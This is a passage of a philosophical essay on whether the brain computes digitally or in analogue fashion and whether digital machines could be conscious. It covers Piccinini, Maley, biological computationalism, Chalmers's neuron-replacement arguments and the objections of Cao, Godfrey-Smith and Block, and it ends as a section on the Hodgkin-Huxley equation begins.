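The broadest notion of computation is *generic computation*, which Piccinini describes in *Situated Neural Representations* as the manipulation of medium-independent vehicles according to rules. A vehicle is whatever carries a signal, and it is medium-independent if we can define it by its function without saying what it is physically. Many things that can be built from different materials are not medium-independent. A flour mill can be made of wood or steel, but it has to grind grain, so any definition of milling must mention a physical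 material. Addition can be defined without mentioning one, because voltages, gears or beads can all stand for the amounts.

The other two notions are narrower. *Digital computation* manipulates strings of digits. Digits come in finitely many types, and their order matters, which is why 12 and 21 are different numbers. *Analogue computation*, as Piccinini and Bahar use the term, manipulates continuous signals.

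They conclude that a series of spikes is not a continuous signal, because each spike is discrete and has a function, and that it is not a string of digits either. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, on the Brains Blog, Piccinini explains that the frequency or fairly exact timing of spikes is what matters, and that digital signals don't depend on either.

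Spikes can be read as digits by dividing time into slots and writing 1 for a slot with a spike and 0 for a slot without one, but without a shared clock, the resulting string depends on where we choose to start the slots. If a neuron fires at 4, 18, 37 and 52 milliseconds, 10-millisecond slots that start at zero give the string 110101. If the slots start 5 milliseconds earlier, the same spikes give 101011. In a computer, a clock signal sets where the slots begin, and McCulloch and Pitts assumed that all neurons keep the same time steps. Brains have rhythms, but nobody has found a clock that divides time in the same way for every neuron.

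The argument that spikes are not a continuous signal is less convincing. The gaps between those four spikes are 14, 19 and 15 milliseconds, and each gap could have had any value in a range. If the next cell responds to the gaps, it responds to a continuous quantity, even though discrete events mark where each gap begins and ends. One could reasonably call this an analogue signal. Piccinini doesn't seem to object to the label. He accepts that neural computation is analogue under another definition, Corey Maley's, and says it is an empirical question whether some neural signals are digital or nearly so.

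Denying that spikes are digits has clearer consequences for theories of cognition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that we think in a "language of thought", whose sentences the brain processes much as an ordinary computer processes strings of symbols. Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that what we know about neurons rules out Fodor's version. He thinks some thoughts may still have a language-like structure, but that the brain encodes them nondigitally. He rejects one common argument that brains aren't digital computers, which is that brains do many things at once and computers do one thing at a time. He points out that the circuits of an ordinary computer also do a huge number of things at once.

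A digital computer can still imitate a brain, since it can record the times of spikes as finely as necessary. Piccinini's definition even helps the functionalist in one respect, because if neural signals are medium-independent, things other than neurons can carry them. A crowd, for example, could do so by passing blank notes at the right moments.

### One number as a voltage and as digits

Maley, also a philosopher, agrees that the brain doesn't compute digitally, but he thinks most people misunderstand what "analogue" means. *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) argues that continuity isn't essential to analogue computation, because some historical analogue computers were not continuous. An essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science describes a component of these computers that had rotating hands like a clock's and produced an output that jumped in steps.

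On Maley's view, a representation is analogue if some physical magnitude grows or shrinks with the magnitude it stands for. In *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, Arvan and Maley illustrate this with fuel gauges. In an old car, the angle of a needle falls smoothly as the tank empties. In many newer cars, the segments of a bar disappear one at a time. Both gauges are analogue, because the needle's angle and the number of segments decrease with the fuel. A gauge that shows the figure "6.5" is digital, because nothing on the display shrinks when the figure changes to "5.5".

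The difference also affects how a machine calculates. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, uses the number 86 as an example. An analogue electronic computer can hold it as 86 volts in a single circuit element. A digital computer needs eight elements to hold it as 01010110, with 5 volts for each 1 and 0 volts for each 0. Suppose both machines have to double 43.

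| Number | Analogue: one element | Digital: eight elements | Elements at 5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 43 volts | 00101011 | 4 |
| 44 | 44 volts | 00101100 | 3 |
| 86 | 86 volts | 01010110 | 4 |

To double a number, the analogue machine uses an amplifier to double the voltage, while a circuit in the digital machine moves every digit one place to the left and puts a 0 in the last place. This doubles a binary number, just as adding a 0 to the end of a decimal number multiplies it by ten. Nothing in the digital machine becomes twice as big, since four elements are at 5 volts both before and after the doubling. Going from 43 to 44 actually reduces the number of elements at 5 volts from four to three.

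The two methods also fail in different ways. If the amplifier multiplies by 2.01 instead of 2, the result is 86.43, and the error carries into the next operation. The digital machine gives exactly 86 as long as each voltage stays close enough to its proper level. Doubling again would take the analogue machine to 172 volts, which might be more than its circuits can supply. The digital machine can represent 172 with its eight digits, but it would need a ninth to represent 344.

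The analogue machine would still be analogue in Maley's sense if it could hold only whole numbers of volts. Many graded signals in the brain consist of countable parts, which is a difficulty for anyone who defines "analogue" by continuity, but not for Maley's account. A fly's photoreceptor, for example, adds up tiny pulses of current, and brighter light produces more of them. That is enough to make its voltage an analogue representation of the light, whether or not the voltage is strictly continuous.

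For the same reason, a crowd can be analogue. People who imitate a neuron by writing voltages on notes use decimal digits, but they could instead hand over piles of pebbles, with one pebble for every hundredth of a millivolt above −100 millivolts. A voltage of −60.00 millivolts would be a pile of 4,000 pebbles, and −60.10 would be a pile of 3,990. So even if the brain is analogue in this sense, that doesn't rule out people doing what it does by passing discrete objects around.

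Maley's biological example is a moth that bats hunt. When a bat calls, neurons in the moth's ear fire more often the louder the sound is. If the sound is faint, the moth turns and flies away from it. If it is loud, the bat is close, and the moth does something erratic, such as closing its wings completely. Maley counts the firing rate as an analogue representation because it rises with the loudness. Piccinini and Bahar would call it neither analogue nor digital, but they wouldn't disagree about how the moth works.

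The moth also has to switch between behaviours. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* points out that an instruction like "if x is greater than 0, do this; otherwise, do that" requires a jump, which a strictly continuous process can't make. A continuous process can closely approximate a jump if a small change in its input has a large enough effect, as happens at a neuron's threshold. In practice, then, a brain that represents quantities in analogue form still needs something like von Neumann's mixture.

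Maley and Piccinini disagree about whether computation requires representation. Maley thinks it does, and that a computing mechanism must respond to the property that represents. For example, changing the voltages that stand for 86 can be a step in a computation, but painting the circuit red can't. Piccinini thinks a system can compute without representing anything. That view would give him a quick answer to Lerchner's claim that computation needs someone to interpret the symbols.

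### Biological computationalism

Maley and Piccinini both think that computation is medium-independent. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think that the computations that support consciousness are not. Their *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* defends a view they call biological computationalism, which they also set out in a 2026 article in *Neuroscience and Biobehavioral Reviews*. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* presents the view as a middle way between computational functionalism and biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to the distinctive properties of living brains and bodies.

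According to the summary in Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, the physical and energetic properties of living tissue help make the brain's computations what they are. On this view, these computations have three features. They are hybrid, because the fluid the brain is made of lets it perform continuous computations alongside discrete ones. They are scale-inseparable, meaning that the activity of molecules, cells and networks doesn't divide into layers that work independently. And they must use little energy, because the brain's supply is limited. Milinkovic and Aru think that mixing scales helps the brain save energy.

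A programmer can ignore the voltages in a computer chip because engineers designed its circuits to push every voltage towards one of two levels and hold it there. This keeps the software separate from the physics, but it takes energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If a diffusing chemical or a change of voltage in a dendrite can do a useful job directly, the brain doesn't have to use energy to maintain that separation.

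The first feature needs some qualification, because the fluid in a small nerve terminal may contain only a handful of free calcium ions, so being fluid doesn't make every quantity continuous. The second has more support, since the electric field around a group of neurons depends on all of them and also shifts the timing of their individual spikes. Saving energy may explain why brains evolved to compute as they do, but an energy-efficient way of doing something needn't be the only way. Milinkovic and Aru would have to show that consciousness depends on how the brain saves energy, and not just on what it does with the energy it has.

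An account of neural computation can also include the brain's chemistry without tying computation to living tissue. *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that an adequate account has to include gene regulation, biochemical signalling and the shapes of neurons as well as synapses and spikes. That is much more than McCulloch and Pitts included, but all of it could still be medium-independent.

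The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more doubtful that consciousness should be understood as computation at all. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he considers why people might think that AI systems could be conscious. As Campero and colleagues summarise his view, consciousness may depend on how organisms regulate their own bodies. This regulation involves every level of an organism, so the brain has no equivalent of the division between software and hardware.

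If Seth is right, functionalists lose the analogy between minds and programs, which makes their view attractive. We move programs between machines all the time, so the analogy makes it easy to imagine moving a mind to a new machine. But anyone moving a mind out of a brain would first have to decide which of the brain's activities belonged to the program, and there might be no good answer.

### What can't be separated might still be simulated

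The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls computing that depends on the individual machine in this way "mortal computation". Suppose a machine has to learn to double a signal, but its flawed amplifier multiplies by 1.9. The machine learns to correct for this by first multiplying the signal by 1.053, since 1.053 × 1.9 is about 2. If you copy the 1.053 to another machine whose amplifier multiplies by 2.1, that machine will multiply signals by about 2.21 instead of 2, because the correction works only for the first machine's flaw.

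A simulation can handle this easily if it includes the amplifier. It multiplies by 1.053 and then by 1.9, and gets the right answer. So we can simulate the whole machine, even though we couldn't copy the software on its own because it isn't cleanly divided from the hardware.

The same reply applies to brains. The claim that a brain's levels are inseparable may be about our understanding, in that we can't understand one level without knowing about the others. But a simulation doesn't need to be understandable level by level. If it gets the small parts and their interactions right, the larger patterns will follow. Jæger and Tveito's computer model, for example, includes how neurons and their electric field affect each other.

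Milinkovic and Aru could fairly answer that this greatly increases how much must be simulated, because a simulation that can't leave out any level has to start from the lowest one that matters. They could also say that the simulation would still not be made of the right material. That objection would not rest on inseparability, so they would need a separate argument that a process with the same pattern of interactions in a different material lacks consciousness.

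In a 2025 NeuroLogica Blog post responding to Milinkovic and Aru, the neurologist Steven Novella doubts that empirical science alone can fully settle what consciousness is and whether it requires biology. He seems right about this part of the disagreement, since experiments could show how tightly the brain's levels interact but not whether a faithful simulation would be conscious.

Timing may be a further obstacle, since brains operate in real time and a computation is normally just a series of steps, however long each takes. Campero and colleagues mention a puzzle from their co-author Derek Shiller about a computer that is paused for a thousand years in the middle of an experience. Does the experience last a thousand years, or does the subject notice nothing? One way to avoid the puzzle is to make the right timing part of the computation. Strictly speaking, this gives up medium independence,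 but Campero and colleagues think it enriches the idea of computation rather than rejecting computational functionalism. A fast enough digital machine could meet the timing requirement.

### The same computation or only the same result

Suppose a digital computer simulates the analogue amplifier doubling 43. The amplifier's output takes a moment to settle. If it starts at 43 volts and closes half of the remaining gap to 86 every microsecond, it passes through 64.5, 75.25 and about 80.6 volts on the way. The simulation calculates each of these values in turn and stores it as digits. A computer could also look up "43 doubled" in a table and get 86 without calculating the intermediate values.

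The amplifier, the simulation and the lookup table all give the same result. The simulation also goes through the same intermediate values as the amplifier, at least at the moments it calculates, but the lookup table doesn't. Only the amplifier has a voltage that grows with the number. The simulation therefore reproduces more than the amplifier's result, but not how the amplifier represents numbers. A choice between "the same computation" and "only the same result" leaves out this possibility.

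Maley would say that the simulation performs a different computation. He grants that digital computers can approximate analogue ones, but says that "the very fact that they approximate" shows that the computations are fundamentally different. Approximation alone does not show this, since a digital computer that keeps eight digits approximates one that keeps sixteen, and both may be doing long division. His account of representation gives him a better reason. If types of computation differ because their representations differ, then a machine that stores 43 as a string of digits is not performing the same computation as the amplifier, however accurate it is. Piccinini's classification has the same consequence, since only the simulation manipulates strings of digits.

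Chalmers need not dispute any of this. He cares whether the simulation has the same fine-grained pattern of causes and effects as the original, and he could accept Maley's judgement about whether to call that the same computation.

Campero and colleagues use two ways of sorting a list to explain the difference between a function and the method used to compute it. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort divides the list into parts, sorts the parts and combines them. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, so they compute the same function by different methods. When people say that one kind of computer can do whatever another can, they usually mean only that it can compute the same functions.

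Campero and colleagues think the important question for consciousness is whether the brain merely uses analogue methods to do something that could also be done digitally, or whether being analogue is itself necessary. In the first case, a close digital approximation of the analogue process might be conscious, but in the second it could not be, even if the mind is computational. Someone who rejects computational functionalism could still think that a digital machine might be conscious, because its hardware happened to meet some non-computational physical condition.

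One classification grades objections to computational functionalism and digital consciousness by how much they would rule out. Objections in the weakest grade, such as the requirement of correct timing, challenge computational functionalism without excluding conscious digital machines. The middle grade covers claims that there are serious obstacles to giving a digital machine the right structure, including Seth's view and earlier work by Aru, who co-wrote the classification. The strongest grade covers claims that digital consciousness is impossible, including the claim that consciousness requires analogue processing.

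A person can therefore accept everything Piccinini and Bahar say about spikes without accepting the strongest grade of objection, that no digital machine could be conscious. Getting to that conclusion from the claim that the brain is analogue requires a reason to think that the physical form of a representation affects experience.

### Panpsychism and scrambled experience

Marcus Arvan and Corey Maley offer such a reason, but it depends on panpsychism, the view that consciousness, or some primitive form of it, is a basic feature of the physical world like mass or charge. They assume a popular version called constitutive micropsychism, which holds that experiences like ours are somehow built from much simpler experiential qualities of the smallest physical things.

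As a sound gets louder, certain neurons fire faster and the sound seems louder to the listener. Arvan and Maley take the physical loudness, the firing rate and the felt loudness to be three magnitudes in an analogue relationship. If experiential qualities belong to microphysical magnitudes, they argue, the brain must combine those magnitudes in an orderly, analogue way; otherwise we would experience a jumble. A digital computer doesn't combine magnitudes this way, because its voltages don't rise and fall with what they represent.

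Arvan and Maley ask us to suppose that 5 volts comes with a simple experience of red and 0 volts with one of green. A computer might use the string 10101011111 to represent a particular shade of blue. If eleven circuit elements hold the string at once, the result is eight patches of red and three of green. If one element goes through the digits in turn, the experience flickers between red and green. Neither case includes an experience of blue. The experience also wouldn't change in a way that matched changes in what the string represented. If the string represented a brightness, raising the number by one would give 10101100000, and half of the red would disappear. Arvan and Maley compare the resulting experience to static on an old television.

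Using more than two voltages wouldn't help. A decimal computer could represent 828 with 8 volts, 2 volts and 8 volts, but the first 8 volts would stand for eight hundred and the last for eight. The designers could assign any ten voltages to the ten digits, in any order, and the program would run the same way. Any match between the voltages and a coherent experience would be a coincidence.

Arvan and Maley don't claim to have shown that micropsychism is true or that the brain is entirely analogue. They accept that a digital machine could behave just as we do, and that functionalism gives no clear reason to deny that it would have coherent experiences. Their argument therefore doesn't support computational functionalists who think consciousness has to be analogue.

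Even a panpsychist could resist Arvan and Maley's argument. When a neuron's firing rate doubles, the same kinds of events happen more often, but no electron gains charge and no ion gains mass. Voltage isn't a property of single particles either, and an electron has the same charge in a wire at 5 volts as in one at 0 volts. So the analogue relationship they describe holds between loudness and the activity of whole cells, whereas micropsychism puts the qualities in particles. They admit that nobody knows how such tiny qualities combine into an experience like ours. Until somebody does, it is hard to say that the particles in a brain combine in the right way and those in a chip don't. The preprint *Non-analogical panpsychism* also argues that AI may be conscious if panpsychism is true, and notes how much Arvan and Maley's reasoning depends on the distinction between analogue and digital and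 on their definition of coherent consciousness.

In the John Templeton Foundation's popular essay *Can Digital Computers Ever Achieve Consciousness?*, Arvan says that if functionalism is false, there are reasons to think that digital people "would experience nothing". Arvan and Maley's article supports a weaker conclusion, since static is still a kind of experience, and rejecting functionalism isn't enough to establish even that conclusion. Someone who identifies pain with a type of brain activity also rejects functionalism, but Arvan and Maley say this view gives no clear reason to rule out consciousness in a digital machine.

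## The view that sameness of function is a matter of degree

A well-known argument that the brain's material makes no difference to experience uses a thought experiment in which someone's neurons are replaced, one at a time, with electronic parts. The argument assumes that an electronic part can do exactly what a neuron does. Some philosophers doubt that a part made of a different material could do that, or that "exactly what a neuron does" has a definite meaning.

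### Replacing neurons one at a time

In a 1980 reply to Searle's paper on the Chinese room, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing the cells in your brain, each giving the same output as the old cell for every input. He predicted that you would probably "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now" (quoted in Rosa Cao, 2022, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*). He thought Searle would have to say that you would gradually stop meaning anything by your words.

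Chalmers (1995) applies the same idea to experience in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defines a system's functional organization by its components, the states each component can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs. He argues that systems with the same fine-grained organization have the same experiences. This principle depends on the grain, meaning how finely we divide a system into parts and the parts into states. The grain is fine enough if it determines how the system is disposed to behave, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough.

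Suppose Chalmers is wrong, and a silicon system with your organization would feel nothing. We can then imagine a series of systems that starts with you and ends with the silicon one. In the first step, a chip replaces one neuron, with tiny devices that convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, an ordinary digital connection can link the chips. Your experience must disappear by the end of the series. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience. Chalmers points out that no known law of nature is that abrupt, so your experience would have to fade gradually.

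Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the series, at a basketball game. Joe raves about the bright red and yellow uniforms, just as you would, but he sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that Joe sees what you see. Searle had suggested that a person in this position might realise they were going blind and try to cry out, only to hear their own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that Joe could not form this new belief, because everything in his brain works as it did before.

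This "fading qualia" argument leaves open whether the silicon system might have vivid experiences of a different kind, such as blue where you see red. To rule that out, Chalmers divides the replacement into ten stages. Red and blue differ so much that at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. He then imagines installing the silicon circuit for that stage beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch that puts one or the other in control. Each time you flip the switch, the colour you see changes, but you never think or say that anything has changed, because your organization is the same either way. Chalmers calls this "dancing qualia" and finds it even harder to believe than Joe's case.

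He applies the same reasoning to crowds. Tiny people could replace the neurons, or people of normal size could do the neurons' work from outside the head by radio. If he is right, a crowd that kept your organization would have your experiences.

Both arguments run roughly as follows:

(1) An artificial part can have exactly the same input-output function as a neuron.

(2) So replacing neurons with such parts leaves the brain's functional organization unchanged.

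(3) If the organization is unchanged, so is everything the person says and judges.

(4) If experience changed greatly while all this stayed the same, a rational, attentive person would be badly mistaken about it.

(5) That is very implausible, so experience probably wouldn't change.

Block rejects the last step. According to Godfrey-Smith, he thinks the argument begs the question, because a replacement that made no difference to behaviour wouldn't show that experience had stayed the same. He assumed that the replacement was possible, despite his doubts about imitating slowly diffusing transmitters and gap junctions, so his objection would apply even to a perfect chip.

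The charge is a little unfair, since Chalmers also relies on the implausibility of a rational person being so wrong about their own experience. But a critic can deny that this is implausible. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, considers a case in which the signals from the back of the brain to the front stay exactly the same. He thinks it would not be at all absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience. Chalmers can reply that people without some impairment are usually right about their experiences, but nobody has tested this in people with a tenth of their brain replaced. He claims only to have shown that denying his principle has more implausible consequences than one might expect, not to have proved it.

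### What a replacement would have to do

Cao disputes (1), which is easy to accept if all a neuron does is fire when it gets enough input. She argues that real neurons do much more, and that each additional job narrows the range of materials that could do everything a neuron does.

Cells use a molecule called ATP to power their chemical reactions, but neurons and astrocytes (star-shaped brain cells that are not neurons) also release it as a signal. A chip that ran on electricity would not need ATP as fuel, but it would need a supply to signal to its neighbours. Some brain cells also produce nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes. Cao concludes that the brain's metabolism is thoroughly intertwined with its information processing.

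She also suggests that a neuron's output should include the changes it makes to itself, because they affect how it will respond later. Suppose a neuron needs three inputs to fire this morning but, after heavy use, only two this afternoon. A chip that copied the morning's rule would match the neuron perfectly until that change. The neuron may not always be the right unit to replace, since some dendrites produce local spikes that release transmitter nearby but rarely affect the rest of the cell. Astrocytes matter too, and in fruit flies they directly control some startle responses. Chalmers allows for this by saying that chips would have to replace such cells as well if they play a role.

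Some of these difficulties would be worst in the middle of the process. Suppose that a neuron releases a chemical that reaches a thousand other cells. Its replacement has to keep releasing the chemical, at the right rate and in the right place, until chips have replaced all thousand. After that, the chips can exchange numbers that represent the chemical instead. So gradual replacement might be impossible even if one could build the final system from scratch. Chalmers thinks that a practical obstacle such as lack of space would not affect the principle behind his argument. That seems right if the obstacle only prevents the surgery, but not if no arrangement of chips could do the brain's work.

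Chalmers also considers the possibility that silicon could never do what a neuron does. He answers that his principle would still be true, because it applies only to systems with the same organization. Consistent with this principle, Mogensen writes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the laws of nature might allow only neurons, glia (astrocytes and similar cells) and the like to have the organization that consciousness requires. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle. But if only a brain could have a brain's organization, the principle gives us no reason to expect a conscious machine.

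Her evidence shows that neurons do many things, but it doesn't show that a mind needs all of them. She illustrates the point about exact duplication with a green brain. Although a brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, probably no set of green materials could perform *exactly* the brain's functions. If so, a green functional duplicate is impossible. A green system that did nearly the same things might still be possible, and that may satisfy a functionalist.

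### No perfect duplicate

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind on the subject, thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate doesn't make sense. We can describe what a system does in more or less detail. Two brains might both recognise a face in under a second, though one takes a millisecond longer. They do the same thing to the nearest tenth of a second, but not to the nearest millisecond. He says it is an ill-posed question how closely the timing has to match for the duplicate to be perfect, because functional similarity only comes in degrees.

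Godfrey-Smith applies this to Chalmers's later claim, in *Reality+*, that a simulation would include any process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. An extra millisecond makes a tiny difference. Godfrey-Smith thinks the experience also differs if the process it depends on lasts a millisecond longer.

Small differences could add up as chips replace more neurons. Suppose each chip responds a tenth of a millisecond later than the neuron it replaces, and a cell fires only if signals from two routes, each 30 neurons long, arrive within 2 milliseconds of each other. Normally the signals arrive together. If chips replace all the neurons on one route and none on the other, the first signal arrives 3 milliseconds late and the cell doesn't fire. Replacing the neurons on the other route too would make the signals arrive together again, so a half-replaced brain could work worse than a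 fully replaced one.

Godfrey-Smith concludes that we have no reason to believe that experience would survive a gradual replacement. It might change "first a little, then a lot." He makes a similar point about dancing qualia, arguing that whatever you noticed yourself when the switch flipped, someone measuring your behaviour finely enough would find a difference.

His objection is therefore quite unlike Block's, though he more or less agrees with Block too. Pelczar draws a similar contrast between Block and Cao in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. According to Pelczar, Block thinks biology contributes something non-functional to consciousness, whereas Cao thinks it contributes functions that nothing else can supply.

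| | Could a chip do exactly what a neuron does? | If it did, would experience stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Yes, in principle | Almost certainly |
| Cao | Probably not | Leaves this open |
| Godfrey-Smith | No, only to some degree | Not necessarily |
| Block | Assumes so for the sake of argument | Not necessarily |

Functionalists can restate the replacement argument so that it doesn't need exact sameness. Suppose Joe's chips make him say "bright red" two milliseconds later than he would have. He is no longer a perfect duplicate of you, but the delay doesn't explain how he could be seeing pink. It would still be odd for a huge change in experience to accompany a tiny change in function.

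Godfrey-Smith can answer that the changes might not stay tiny. But if they grew large enough to affect what Joe noticed and said, functionalists would expect his experience to change too. Chalmers mentions that as we fall asleep, our experience fades and our functioning changes with it. The grain objection thus shows that a replacement might fail to preserve a mind, but not that experience can change while function stays the same.

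### Brain waves in flies

Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that his argument about grain doesn't show that biological details matter to experience. His case that they do matter starts from two features of nervous systems. Neurons influence particular other neurons across synapses, and the brain also has large-scale patterns of electrical activity, such as oscillations that scalp electrodes can detect. These oscillations depend largely on ion movements too weak to set off spikes. In people, they seem to play a part in attention, sleep, anaesthesia and combining information from the senses.

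He describes two experiments that suggest something similar in fruit flies. In 2003 van Swinderen and Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view while recording from its brain. They found a response between 20 and 30 hertz (the beta range) and a slower wave. A reward changed the beta response but not the slow wave. The beta response was sensitive to the object's shape but not to how its lighting differed from the background's, and the slow wave was the other way round. In a sleep-like state, the beta response became much weaker while the slow wave did not. The beta response therefore seemed to reflect attention to the object, rather than just the light reaching the eye.

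Grabowska and colleagues (2020) showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Each flicker left a trace in the fly's brain that revealed which object the fly was attending to. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and without intervention their brain activity matched the larger object's flicker more closely. The experimenters then used light to activate a reward circuit in the fly's brain, so that it came to associate the smaller object with reward. Afterwards the fly was more likely to attend to the smaller object, and its beta oscillations became locked to that object's flicker. If an object flickers five times a second and the brain oscillates at 25 hertz, for example, locking means that each flicker arrives at the same point in every fifth cycle.

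The experiments link oscillations to attention, but a camera's autofocus also selects one object over another, and few people think it experiences either object. In the second experiment, researchers intervened on the reward circuit, not the oscillations, so the oscillations could have been a by-product of attention. To find out whether the oscillations do anything, researchers would have to disrupt them without otherwise altering the spikes, which would be difficult because spikes and oscillations affect each other.

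Godfrey-Smith makes the link to experience in another way. Whatever we attend to at any moment comes together with a background of bodily feeling, mood and energy. An overall pattern of activity that all the senses can disturb would explain why experience is unified in this way. The match is suggestive, but a weather system also has an overall state that many things disturb. So the pattern might be necessary for an experience like ours, but something else would have to explain why there is any experience at all.

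He leaves open the possibility that non-living things can be conscious. An artificial system might have diffuse patterns of activity like a brain's, but he thinks they would have to exist physically in the system, not just in a model it runs. On his view, present-day computers lack such patterns whatever program they run, whereas even jellyfish-like animals with a few thousand neurons have them.

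### Electrical and chemical signals

In his 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, Block suggests that consciousness might require a different feature of the brain, its electrochemical processing, which constantly switches between electrical signals within cells and chemical signals between them. He distinguishes a *role*, such as adding two numbers, from its *realizer*, the mechanism that does the adding, which might use transistors, relays or gears. He thinks consciousness may depend on the realizers of the brain's computations as well as on the computations themselves.

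In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block called the electrochemical idea "just a speculation" and assigned each side of the wider dispute a 50% probability. His evidence comes partly from comb jellies, which, at least at one stage of life, have an electrical nervous system that uses chemical synapses only where it connects to sense organs and muscles. Block regards comb jellies as an evolutionary dead end, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems gave rise to much more complex animals, including humans.

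This is weak evidence about consciousness. Comb jellies are still alive, and a lineage can stay simple for many reasons. Chemical synapses may also have helped other animals in a way not directly related to experience. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the paper, Block considers whether the advantage lay in learning or in one neuron's ability to inhibit another, though he notes that electrical synapses can also inhibit.

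Godfrey-Smith raises a similar problem. A brain that relied on broadcasting chemicals would be slow, and one that passed current directly from cell to cell would be fast but might be hard to rewire through learning. Alternating between the two is a sensible design, but he doesn't see how it helps to explain why there is any experience. He thinks his own proposal at least begins to explain this.

Block objected in turn that modern electric lights constantly expose us to flicker, which might affect our brains' oscillations. If the oscillations matter so much to experience, he asked, why don't we notice obvious effects? Godfrey-Smith answers only, "Good question." He could have mentioned that strobe lights can make people see colours and patterns that aren't there, though this wouldn't show that the oscillations themselves are responsible, because neurons in the visual system also spike in time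 with a strobe.

The blog post also objects that every realizer fills some lower-level role. A synapse realizes the role of passing on a signal, but a vesicle within it has the role of delivering transmitter, and the vesicle's parts have roles of their own. If so, Block and the functionalist may disagree only about which level matters. Block admits that someone could call the lower levels computational too, but replies that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that isn't computational.

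He says that the mechanism counts, not the material, so neurons might work with different ions. This makes his view harder to separate from functionalism. He contrasts this emphasis on mechanism with Seth's emphasis on the material, though *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* places Seth between functionalism and biological naturalism. But a mechanism can allow different materials without being computational. Block gives the example of freezing, which both water and molten iron can do. A computer can carry out the corresponding computations without freezing anything, just as Searle's simulated storm makes nobody wet. If consciousness is like freezing, several materials might be able to fill its causal role while no computation could, which would rule out only the computational kind of functionalism.

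### The same brain on another day

The speed of a brain's signalling also changes over the day. Body temperature commonly rises by about half a degree to a degree Celsius between early morning and evening. As a rule of thumb, ion channels open and close about three times faster for every 10 degrees of warming, so one degree speeds them up by a factor of 3^0.1, or about 12%. A step that took 1 millisecond then takes about 0.9 milliseconds. This warming doesn't make coffee taste radically different in the evening, so a difference of a tenth of a millisecond in each cell can't by itself transform experience.

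Chalmers uses changes of this kind to argue against the view that experience depends on details beneath the level of function. The molecules in our brains change constantly while our neurons continue to function. If such changes could alter experience without our noticing, our own qualia might be changing all the time. Few people would accept this, but Schwitzgebel's point about introspection makes it hard to rule out completely.

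Godfrey-Smith can agree that most tiny differences hardly matter. He claims only that they are real, so your experience this evening might differ very slightly from the one you would have had with a cooler brain. He can't reasonably claim that any departure from perfect sameness puts experience at risk, because ordinary daily changes in brain temperature would then put it at risk.

The brain's natural variation provides a rough standard for a replacement, but the pattern of the differences matters as well as their size. Suppose that 100 neurons each run faster or slower than usual, independently, by typically 10%. Their average speed is off by only about 1%, because most of the differences cancel out. If 100 chips all run 10% slow, their average is off by 10%. Warming the brain also shifts its cells in the same direction, but it affects all of them, which helps to keep them in step. A brain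 with chips in one region and neurons in the next would not have that advantage.

Brains also work to stay stable. A neuron whose input falls for a long time can make itself more sensitive. A chip might match a neuron closely on the day of the operation but fail to make these adjustments over the following weeks. So although a brain tolerates its own variation, it may not tolerate the same amount in a part that doesn't help to correct it.

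The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, compares the stable patterns in a nervous system to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it changes. On this view, a description at the level of single cells may be too detailed to show what stays the same. Cao agrees that descriptions at an intermediate level would be useful, but doubts that they would fit systems made of very different materials.

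### Which grain counts

If sameness of function comes in degrees, functionalists can say that sameness of mind does too. Pelczar describes mainstream functionalism as including the view that systems with similar organization have correspondingly similar mental properties. This view doesn't require a perfect duplicate, but it does require some way to tell which similarities count, since any two systems are alike in some respects and different in others.

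The choice of grain also affects Putnam's case for multiple realizability. Cao reports a reply by the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who argue that two kinds of brain may seem to share one mental state because we describe the mind coarsely and the brain finely. If we describe pain loosely enough for a person and an octopus to share it, their brains may also be alike at that level of detail, and a closer look that reveals differences between the brains will probably reveal differences between the pains too.

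If functions are described very coarsely, too many systems count as having minds, as Block argued with his nation of China example. Very fine descriptions exclude too many systems, and the finest would allow only neurons, and perhaps only one person's neurons at one moment. Cao accepts that detailed functionalism leads towards a biologically chauvinistic view, on which only creatures built much like us have minds like ours. She still counts herself a functionalist, because she thinks the brain's material matters for what it does. A functionalist and an identity theorist might therefore agree about exactly which systems have minds, but for different reasons.

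The right grain may also vary from one mental capacity to another. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about machines reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's functions would matter. To find the right grain for recognising faces, experimenters can change one detail at a time and see when performance suffers. For experience, they would have to rely on what people say and do, which Block and Schwitzgebel think might stay the same even when experience changes.

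## Whether small errors grow and whether brain dynamics can be computed

A simulation of a brain, at whatever level of detail matters for a mind, could match the brain almost perfectly from one moment to the next and still end up in a quite different state over time, because small errors can grow. Some critics make the stronger claim that a brain does things no digital computer could calculate.

### Stepping through an equation

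The classic equation for a spiking membrane comes from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who published it in 1952 after experiments on the giant axon of the squid:

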